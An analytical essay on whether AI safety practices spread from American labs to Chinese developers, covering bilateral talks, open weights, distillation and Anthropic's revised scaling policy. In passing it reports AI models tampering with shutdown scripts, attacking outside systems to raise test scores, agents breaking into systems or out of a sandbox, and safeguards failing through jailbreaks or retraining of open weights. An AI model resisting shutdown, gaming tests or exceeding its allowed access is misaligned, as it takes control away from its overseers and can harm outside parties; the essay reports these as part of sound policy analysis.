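In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. They had not formally discussed its risks for two years. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety. That is Anthropic's phrase, but Xie applied it to two governments and may have got it from another source.

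The talks gave Chinese officials a reason to show that their country took severe risks seriously, and gave companies a reason not to embarrass those officials. GLM-5.3's delay and Framework 3.0 both came in the months before a second meeting between Xi and Trump, while ByteDance's department and DeepSeek's policy came around the time of that meeting or after it. By 15 October, AI Safety in China was discussing what would follow the meeting.

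The only evidence that the talks caused the changes is their timing, which also fits the other events of 2026. None of the companies cited the talks as a reason. Chinese experts also had reservations about American terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would accept mutual exchange on tests and incidents, but not frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The talks could therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to act on safety while giving them a reason not to credit an American company.

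### The best case for American influence

The shutdown test shows how American ideas can reach Chinese companies without competition. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had rewritten a script meant to shut it down. TC260 later added shutdown-script tampering to a national framework. In November 2026 Concordia AI found the same behaviour in the evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. DeepSeek published its policy eight days later, listing loss of control as one of four risks.

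Concordia AI has been involved in almost every stage of this process. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework that DeepSeek uses for its red lines, and it has joined TC260's working group on AI safety. Few other organisations can explain Californian experiments to both Chinese regulators and developers. Summits played a similar role for the pledges, as did CAICT when it cited Anthropic's RSP to the signatories.

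These intermediaries changed what Chinese companies and officials thought a responsible developer should do. The 2023 filing rules were mostly about forbidden content. By late 2026, DeepSeek had a risk policy with thresholds, ByteDance had a department for alignment and preparedness, and Z.ai had given trusted partners early access. Chinese developers would probably have come to worry about hacking on their own, but it is much harder to believe that they would have settled on the same practices, and some of the same names for them, within three years of the American companies.

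American labs' failures were influential too. TC260's third example, the model that attacked outside systems to raise its test score, closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. American labs and their critics publish detailed accounts of such incidents, and Chinese regulators can learn from them even if they don't admire the company responsible.

This case is strong on content, but the American labs' published research was one important source among several. Palisade is a nonprofit, independent experts wrote the EU's code, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied testing software to Shanghai.

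### The best case for Beijing and the technology

Chinese companies could read both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks for more than two and a half years before August 2026. Even the three that had signed the Seoul commitments had published nothing similar by October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table from that November, lists dated policies for five American-owned companies and none for DeepSeek. Then several Chinese companies changed their practice between August and December 2026. Frameworks that had been available for years cannot easily explain such a sudden change.

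If anything, the American example had become weaker. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, six months before the first of these changes, which should have reduced the pressure on Chinese companies.

The models' abilities and the government's attention to AI, by contrast, did change at the right time to be causes. GLM-5.3 and M4 were the first Chinese models whose developers publicly described alarming hacking abilities. Political attention had been growing since April 2025, when, according to AI Safety in China, the Politburo held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) links the success of R1 to Chinese leaders' new confidence and their promises of better AI laws. In 2026 Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time.

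Beijing also has its own reasons to want cautious companies. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, argues that tighter rules and a willingness to slow releases make sense if China's leaders see themselves in a decade-long competition over whose AI developing countries will use. Open models help China compete. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that they bring China goodwill and could bring business to its cloud companies. A serious attack using a downloaded Chinese model would put both at risk, so officials would have a reason to care about safeguards even if no American company had any.

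The best reply is that Mythos Preview was a new kind of example. Anthropic had never before announced a flagship model and kept it from the public, and four months later Z.ai delayed its own model. Ideas also take time to pass through think tanks and standards committees. Both points are fair, and they are the main reason confidence in the verdict on Z.ai is only medium.

Beijing's role was also limited. No known rule required Z.ai to wait, ByteDance to hire alignment researchers or DeepSeek to publish a policy. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive AI law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe". Officials gave companies reasons to take severe risks seriously, but mostly let them decide how to respond.

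Even so, the case that Beijing and the technology caused the changes weakens the race-to-the-top explanation more than the case for American influence weakens the alternative. Anthropic's theory predicts that companies will act because a rival has acted, so it has to explain the timing. Borrowed names and tests would be expected in any field where one country publishes first. Better evidence for the theory would be a costly practice that a company adopted without encouragement from Chinese officials or pressure from a dangerous result. ByteDance's promise of computing power for its safety researchers comes closest, if the researchers get it.

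## What limits the spread of safety practice between the two countries?

American and Chinese AI companies share few customers and compete for few of the same researchers. Political distrust also makes American safety advice easy to dismiss. Many American safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, as most Chinese developers do. Shortages of money and chips explain less than Chinese companies suggest, because Alibaba has far more of both than Z.ai but scored almost the same in the 2026 safety index.

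### Separate markets

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by people or companies from China or another country it does not serve, wherever that company operates. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that some groups had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the ban the first such policy at a major American AI company.

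Restrictions do not fully cut Chinese companies off from American AI. OpenAI and Google legally sell advanced AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's ban, according to reports cited in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026).

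Chinese users who get Claude through workarounds put little pressure on anyone over safety. An engineer at Ant Group who uses it this way may tell colleagues at Alibaba that it writes better code, and Alibaba may try to catch up. But that engineer has no contract with Anthropic and little reason to ask Anthropic or Alibaba how it tests whether its models will help someone make biological weapons.

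Foreign customers matter more. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026) reports that MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. That share was down from 72% a year earlier, but only because domestic sales grew even faster than foreign revenue, which more than tripled to $71 million. Moonshot's overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue by February, according to TechNode (2026). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society account of Shanghai's World AI Conference, explains that text models earn little inside China, so foreign demand drives the companies' growth.

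If all of MiniMax's foreign customers compared it with Claude, *s* in the first section's inequality, *s* × *v* > *c*, would be about 61%. At the invented cost of 3% of revenue, MiniMax should then adopt the practice if lagging would cost it even 5% of its foreign sales.

So far, *v*, the loss from lagging, may be even smaller than that. DoorDash, the American delivery company, gives "lower-level work" to Kimi, and its chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the result was "better quality, cheaper cost". DoorDash is only one customer, but buyers who care most about safety can already choose Claude, so those who pick a cheaper Chinese model probably care less about it.

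Chinese companies respond to foreign opinion when it threatens their sales. Graylin reports that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, and that firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could count against them there. Foreign customers could similarly come to require safety documents, especially European customers with their own duties under the AI Act.

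American cloud companies could also ask for safety test results. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sacra, an investment research firm, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If those companies have to negotiate an agreement, they could require the test results as part of it, and Moonshot would have a strong financial reason to supply them.

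### Money and computing power

China's independent AI developers spend much more on research than they earn. The figures for Z.ai come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. The dollar conversions use the exchange rate implied by The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
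| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Research as a multiple of revenue | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |

OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Mo and Goh's *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth*. Many safety tests cost about the same whatever the size of the company. If a thorough testing programme cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 0.05% of OpenAI's revenue but about 4% of MiniMax's, so *c*, the relative cost, would be some 85 times higher for MiniMax.

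But the same $10 million would be less than 2% of MiniMax's research budget. Z.ai can also afford to test its models. In July it raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to pay for six years of research at its current rate of spending.

Price competition also puts more pressure on some companies than on others. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, plans to cut the cost of running its next model to about a third of M3's at launch and pass savings on to customers, Yicai reports. But Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between January and the end of August.

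Competition on speed is probably a bigger obstacle. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days, according to Fortune. Directors who saw that will be nervous about holding back a finished model. Z.ai still delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights a month later, so the pressure does not rule out a short delay.

Chips are the other shortage. Developers at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Curry (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* that demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers.

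Several people at the conference blamed American export controls for weaker safety. They argued that labs short of computing power cut corners, so Washington would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. A lab that cannot serve its paying customers will be reluctant to reserve machines for tests that earn nothing.

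The argument is less convincing because safety tests need far less computing power than training. In the British and American institutes' simulated network attack, K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion in all. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said on the company's August earnings call that a Chinese model is trained on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Yicai. A hundred tests as large as the network attack would therefore use at most about 0.3% as many tokens as one training run. Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic to process in training as in a test. Agent tests are slow and need skilled staff, but they should not take up much of a developer's hardware.

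How companies divide their computing power may matter more than how much they have. Yan said MiniMax allocates it according to a model's stage of development, business needs and marginal returns. Under that rule, a biological-weapons test has no obvious return until a customer or regulator asks for one. Tang said Z.ai had spent a month on extra training to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which suggests the company could find a good deal of computing power for something it considered a priority.

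Graylin found that China's leading labs generally treat safety as rule compliance rather than a research priority. That would explain Alibaba's record better than a lack of resources does. The same explanation fits xAI, which has plenty of money and chips but scored lower than both Alibaba and Z.ai.

### Why Chinese companies depend on open weights

Open weights give Chinese developers an audience they would struggle to reach otherwise. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones.

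The companies hope to earn money from this audience indirectly. Alibaba gives Qwen away and sells the cloud services that run it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its flagship model, which may have brought Alibaba's cloud business new customers from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other companies that install and run their models. A customer in Berlin that distrusts Chinese servers can run these models on its own machines, which removes one of the main objections to buying from China.

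According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese labs also see open releases as a way to gain credibility with their peers abroad. The Chinese government promotes open technology as a contribution to poorer countries and contrasts it with American restrictions.

Competition has already spread open release among Chinese companies in much the way that Amodei hopes it will spread safety. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. After rivals won users with open ones, Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Chinese developers therefore do copy a practice when they see a competitor gain from it, but the practice they copied makes several American safeguards useless:

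| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on who the user is | Work | Do not apply |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Monitoring and account suspensions | Work | The developer cannot see who is using the model |
| Correction or withdrawal of a faulty version | Works | Old copies remain in use |
| Trained refusals | Work until a user finds a jailbreak | Also fail if someone trains them away |
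| Removal of dangerous material from training data | Works | Works unless someone trains the knowledge back in |

A Chinese developer that wanted the first four protections to hold would have to stop publishing weights and give up much of its audience, a much larger sacrifice than adding a filter. American companies seldom publish the weights of their strongest models, so they have less reason to develop safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, and Chinese companies have fewer examples to copy.

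There are exceptions, such as a test OpenAI ran before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. A Chinese company could adopt that test without changing its business.

Chinese companies are also starting to earn more from models they host themselves. Sales through Z.ai's open platform and API rose from 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86% a year later. American-style filters and account checks would work for those customers. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, and lab leaders told Graylin that this was a business decision. If more companies find that closed models pay better, the technical obstacle to copying American safeguards will shrink, whether or not anyone there is worried about safety.

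### Distrust

American labs often criticise Chinese safety practices while calling for restrictions on Chinese companies. In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered written questions from a congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, including one about how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign models. Clark replied in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that one important step was to keep DeepSeek from "the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers". He also asked for more government testing of foreign models.

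Clark had evidence for his safety concerns. Anthropic asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused only four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark acknowledged that DeepSeek's models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks. But a manager at DeepSeek would have seen a competitor criticise the company's safety and then ask the American government to cut off its supply of chips. The manager could naturally conclude that the criticism was a pretext, even if all the test results were correct.

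Accusations of distillation have made relations worse. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and American labs' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models this way. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated entities of distilling Claude on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot. If the accusations are true, Anthropic has good reason to be angry, but they still make it hard for the company to teach safety practices to Chinese companies.

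That June, the US government also gave Chinese companies an argument against American caution when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic took both models offline. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government had acted after learning that users could jailbreak Fable 5. Z.ai, which opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the next day, responded to the American limits by calling for radical openness.

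Fable 5 was publicly available again by August, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose an American model overnight. In the South China Morning Post column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) argued that the cut-off drew the world's attention to China's open alternatives. A Chinese executive could reasonably have concluded that when an American company restricts a model, it makes commercial sense for its rivals to offer theirs more freely.

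Some Americans are also suspicious of the labs' motives. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw open models as a serious competitive threat. That is probably too cynical, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public, and this worries people with no commercial interest in the matter. But if an American technology executive reads the labs' safety arguments this way, Chinese executives are unlikely to be more charitable.

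Chinese companies have adopted practices that American critics wanted, despite distrust. Clark complained in 2025 that DeepSeek had no published policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek published one. It took its red lines from Shanghai and its wording from Brussels, which may have been easier to accept than an American competitor's policy.

People at the Shanghai conference were willing to cooperate with Americans on some subjects. Several, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their main doubt was whether the United States would keep an agreement. Graylin thinks proposals about criminals who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons have a better chance than those about loss of control, which he found largely absent from the labs' priorities. Paul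 Triolo, who wrote another part of the same account, saw more interest in severe risks than a year earlier, mainly among research institutes and evaluators.

### Do researchers still move between the two countries?

Some senior researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, who runs ByteDance's Seed, joined the company from Google in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. They know from experience how American labs work, and the head of ByteDance's new safety department reports to Wu. But neither man is known mainly for safety research, and two cases are too few to show how often safety specialists move between the countries.

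American and Chinese companies probably compete for fewer of the same candidates than they once did. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a deep pool of Chinese AI talent that is increasingly educated in China. They also cite reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions, which would make it harder for them to meet foreign colleagues, let alone work for a foreign company.

American restrictions also affect researchers. The June order applied even to foreign nationals who worked at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Under the order, a Chinese safety researcher in San Francisco could not use the models he or she was hired to make safe. Even a short-lived order like this gives a Chinese graduate a reason to prefer an employer in Beijing.

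ByteDance's safety openings in Beijing could have a wider effect than those in San Jose. A researcher in Beijing can choose between ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai without needing a visa, so if ByteDance attracts good people by promising them computing power, its Chinese rivals may have to offer the same. The race to the top would then take place inside China, even though few of the researchers had considered an American job.

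### Could distillation spread safety by accident?

A company that trains its model on Claude's answers might copy some of Claude's caution along with its abilities. If the training data include refusals, the new model could learn to refuse similar requests. It might also not learn dangerous skills, because Anthropic's filters block many requests for help with serious cyberattacks and so keep answers to them out of the data.

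The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the second effect may explain K3's uneven results. K3 rivalled leading American models on general benchmarks but scored less than half as well as the best of them at building cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, it would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. The British and American institutes had switched off the American models' filters for the test, so they measured skills that ordinary Claude users could rarely see.

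This is a guess, and the results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that Chinese models have trailed American ones in hacking since at least early 2025. The British institute had already estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, and K3's scores fit that estimate. Moonshot's training on Claude's outputs is also only alleged, and even if it happened, nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's training data came from Claude.

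There is even less reason to think that K3 inherited Claude's refusals, since K3 helped the testers with attacks without objecting. We would expect this from deliberate distillation, because a developer wants useful answers and can easily delete the refusals before training. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs, which would seldom include refusals.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same base model, one on Claude's answers and the other on a similar amount of data from elsewhere, and then comparing how often each refuses and how well each can hack. The institutes' tests of K3 had no such comparison, so they can't show whether Claude's outputs made any difference.

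Any protection filters provide this way would probably be brief. A developer whose distilled model lacked hacking skills could add them with further training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, without querying Claude.

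## Does the rivalry weaken the American example, and would a larger American lead help?

Competition has weakened the American example, though the evidence points more to rivalry among American companies than to rivalry with China. A larger lead over China would give American companies time for safety only if they also stopped racing each other. A larger lead would probably also give Chinese companies less reason to copy American ones.

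### What Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. That commitment always had an exception. A clause in version 2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter issue *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

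Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes much further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two can differ greatly. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that would stop even well-resourced attackers. Regardless of what others do, it promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on the likeliest threats.

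An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
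| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| At least one of those competitors cannot make the argument, or Anthropic cannot tell | No delay |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard at comparable cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The appendix doesn't mention the third situation, which applies whenever the first two don't. In a close race, one careless company at the frontier, whether in California or Beijing, is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay. Anthropic would still have to explain its decision. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

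The promise to delay while in the lead is a poor model for Chinese companies, because a developer that is several months behind could adopt it word for word and never have to delay.

### Which rivals caused the change?

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It writes that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

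The announcement of the new policy also cites an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

There is no mention of China in either document, and no blame for any particular rival. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions OpenAI and Google DeepMind only as companies that followed its example. It also complains that governments now put competitiveness ahead of safety. Rivalry with China may be one reason they do, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection there.

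Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes pressure both among the labs and between the two countries, but its clearest example is American. Around the time of the rewrite, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. No Chinese company could have competed for that contract. Some consumers rewarded Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, but the episode shows that an American rival can quickly take business that a more cautious lab gives up.

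Chinese companies could also affect Anthropic's promise to delay, since a developer a few months behind might count as a competitor that will "soon" have a comparable model. But OpenAI and Google alone are enough to deny Anthropic a clear lead, so it would probably have no duty to delay even without Chinese competitors.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had only themselves to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling regulation. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This criticism applies less to Anthropic, which has supported several laws, but a law that bound all the American labs would have removed much of the pressure that Anthropic describes.

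### How far the other labs retreated

In its July 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

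The dates complicate that accusation. OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite cannot have caused it. But Anthropic had included an exception of its own in October 2024, and OpenAI may have copied that or had the same fairly obvious idea.

The institute's reviewers want companies to keep the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The institute is not neutral on this, since it scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Its reviewers still gave Anthropic's rewritten framework a B-, the best grade in that area, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- and DeepSeek an F. The American example was weaker than before, but still far stronger than anything those three companies had published by June.

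Critics of the rewrite object mainly to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. His colleague Ruben Bloom sees the broken promise as part of a pattern. In 2022, employees reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, credits Anthropic for admitting the change openly, but expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

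The defenders argue that the old promise no longer served its purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says companies know too little about future models to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admits the company misjudged how the politics would develop, but points out that the new version is more transparent in ways outsiders can verify. The researcher known as davidad thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that in 2026 racing is the better way to protect people.

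Karnofsky may well be right that Anthropic should not pause alone, but the critics have the better argument about influence. A company considering whether to copy a demanding promise wants to know whether the first company will keep it. After Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, an executive in Hangzhou could reasonably expect an American company to keep a promise to pause only until that became difficult. Bowman's point applies to less demanding practices, such as regular risk reports, which a Chinese company could copy without trusting Anthropic. The retreat also has not stopped Chinese companies from adding safeguards, since Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all announced theirs afterward.

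### The case for a larger lead

Three months after the rewrite, Anthropic did name China in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and in the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. To bring about the first, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI.

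Most of the paper is about military power and repression by the Chinese Communist Party. Its argument about safety depends on four claims:

- A close race between the two countries makes companies skip precautions and governments reluctant to regulate.
- Tighter controls can produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.
- American companies would spend part of that lead on safety.
- The lead would give Americans more influence over safety in China.

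The claim about close races is plausible, and Anthropic's own policy supports it, since fear of less careful rivals led the company to drop a safety promise. But the same policy shows that the rivals need not be Chinese. Let *A* be the leading company's lead over its nearest American rival, in months, and *C* its lead over the nearest Chinese one. The time it can spend on extra precautions without losing first place is

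min(*A*, *C*)

If the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and four months ahead of Chinese companies, it has two months before a competitor catches up. Extending the lead over China to 18 months would not change that. A larger lead over China helps only if something else, such as a law or an agreement, stops the American companies from overtaking each other. That would be easier to arrange in one country than in two, which is a good argument for Anthropic's position. But the company had complained in February that safety had made little headway with the federal government.

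Companies can also take some precautions during a close race. By its own account, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of its sandbox. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are much shorter than 12 months, but neither company waited for a larger lead over China before accepting them.

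Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper about two weeks after it appeared, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams do not know one another's abilities. In the model, adding teams increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher. This result shows that less competition is not always safer, but it is only a partial answer to Anthropic because it concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage.

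### Could the United States get such a lead?

Anthropic bases its hopes for a larger American lead on chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that stricter chip controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

So far an advantage in chips has not produced a comparable advantage in models. In May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months". In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was about as good at building cyberattacks as the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public four months earlier. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and expects the gap to widen if the US government closes those routes. That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and the lead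 would have to grow from four months to at least a year.

Ding warns that chip controls also speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and encourage suppliers to reorganise out of Washington's reach. How much this matters depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a temporary advantage could be decisive. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to replace the restricted chips, and the controls will have brought only a short-lived gain despite their serious drawbacks.

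Ding expects the longer timetable. His research on electricity and other general-purpose technologies found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them, while Anthropic writes that a government could put new military capabilities to use "in weeks, not years". He also jokes that transformative AI always seems to be two years away, which is less convincing now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. His argument about adoption has held up better, because a proof can be correct the day a model writes it, while an army still has to buy equipment, change its procedures and train people. A reader replied under the article that Ding had hardly considered AI that rapidly improves itself, which could shorten both timetables.

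### Would the leader slow down?

The best evidence that an American company would use its lead for safety is Anthropic's promise, in its scaling policy, to delay while it is clearly ahead. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was significant, and the promise doesn't bind OpenAI, Google or xAI.

The May paper is less reassuring. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and American models spread through the world economy. Anthropic writes that the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but the paper doesn't describe any company slowing down. The lead cannot keep growing while American companies pause for a long time. If they were 18 months ahead and paused for 12, they would end up six months ahead, assuming that Chinese companies kept up their pace.

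Ding also argues that the paper presents a false choice between two futures, because China could keep pace on AI without repression spreading everywhere. He points out that the two countries' AI industries are already entangled. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Policies meant to separate the two industries would therefore affect American companies as well.

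### Can a company hold its rivals back and still hope they copy it?

Anthropic writes that a responsible lead "augments our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere", and the main mechanism in its paper is leverage. If China depends on American goodwill for technology or trade, Washington can ask for safety measures in return. That might work, but it would be bargaining between governments rather than a race to the top.

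A race to the top needs companies that compete for the same customers, and there would be far fewer of them in Anthropic's preferred future, where Chinese AI companies would compete abroad only in a narrow group of autocracies. MiniMax, for example, earns 61% of its revenue abroad. The first section's invented figures assume that a company that lags on safety loses 10% of its revenue from customers who compare it with a safer rival, and that adopting the safety practice costs 3% of its total revenue. If all of MiniMax's foreign customers made that comparison, it would risk 6.1% of its revenue by lagging, so it would adopt the practice. If the controls cut the customers making that comparison to 5% of its revenue, it would risk only 0.5% and have no commercial reason to adopt the practice.

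Chinese researchers and officials may also become less willing to cooperate. Ding writes in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. He sees a particular drawback if on-chip verification proves useful. This method builds checks into AI chips so that outsiders can confirm how a developer uses them, but American chipmakers cannot put such checks into chips that China makes for itself. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge the tradeoff.

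Trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies is in tension with setting an example for them, but Anthropic can consistently do both. It wants them to copy its safeguards, not its capabilities, and it can publish the safeguards while opposing the sale of chips that help with capabilities. A company doesn't need the latest chips to write a risk policy or train a model to refuse dangerous requests. An American lead also offers some protection even if no Chinese company copies the safeguards. Defenders had about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to fix the flaws that such models can find. With an American lead of 18 months, they would have had more than four times as long.

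This defence is convincing if the race to the top has already failed to reach China, and Anthropic comes close to admitting that it has. The paper acknowledges that more researchers in China now worry about AI risks, but says this has not produced safety practices as good as American ones. Its evidence includes an independent assessment from April, which found that Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than leading American models. DeepSeek's risk policy and several other changes came later, so the judgement is somewhat out of date.

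Holding rivals back looks much weaker as a way to make the race to the top succeed. Chinese companies have adopted some American ideas despite the controls, but mostly through Shanghai, Brussels and their own regulators. They have little reason to take advice directly from a company that is lobbying to cut off their chip supply.

### Limits that every company would share

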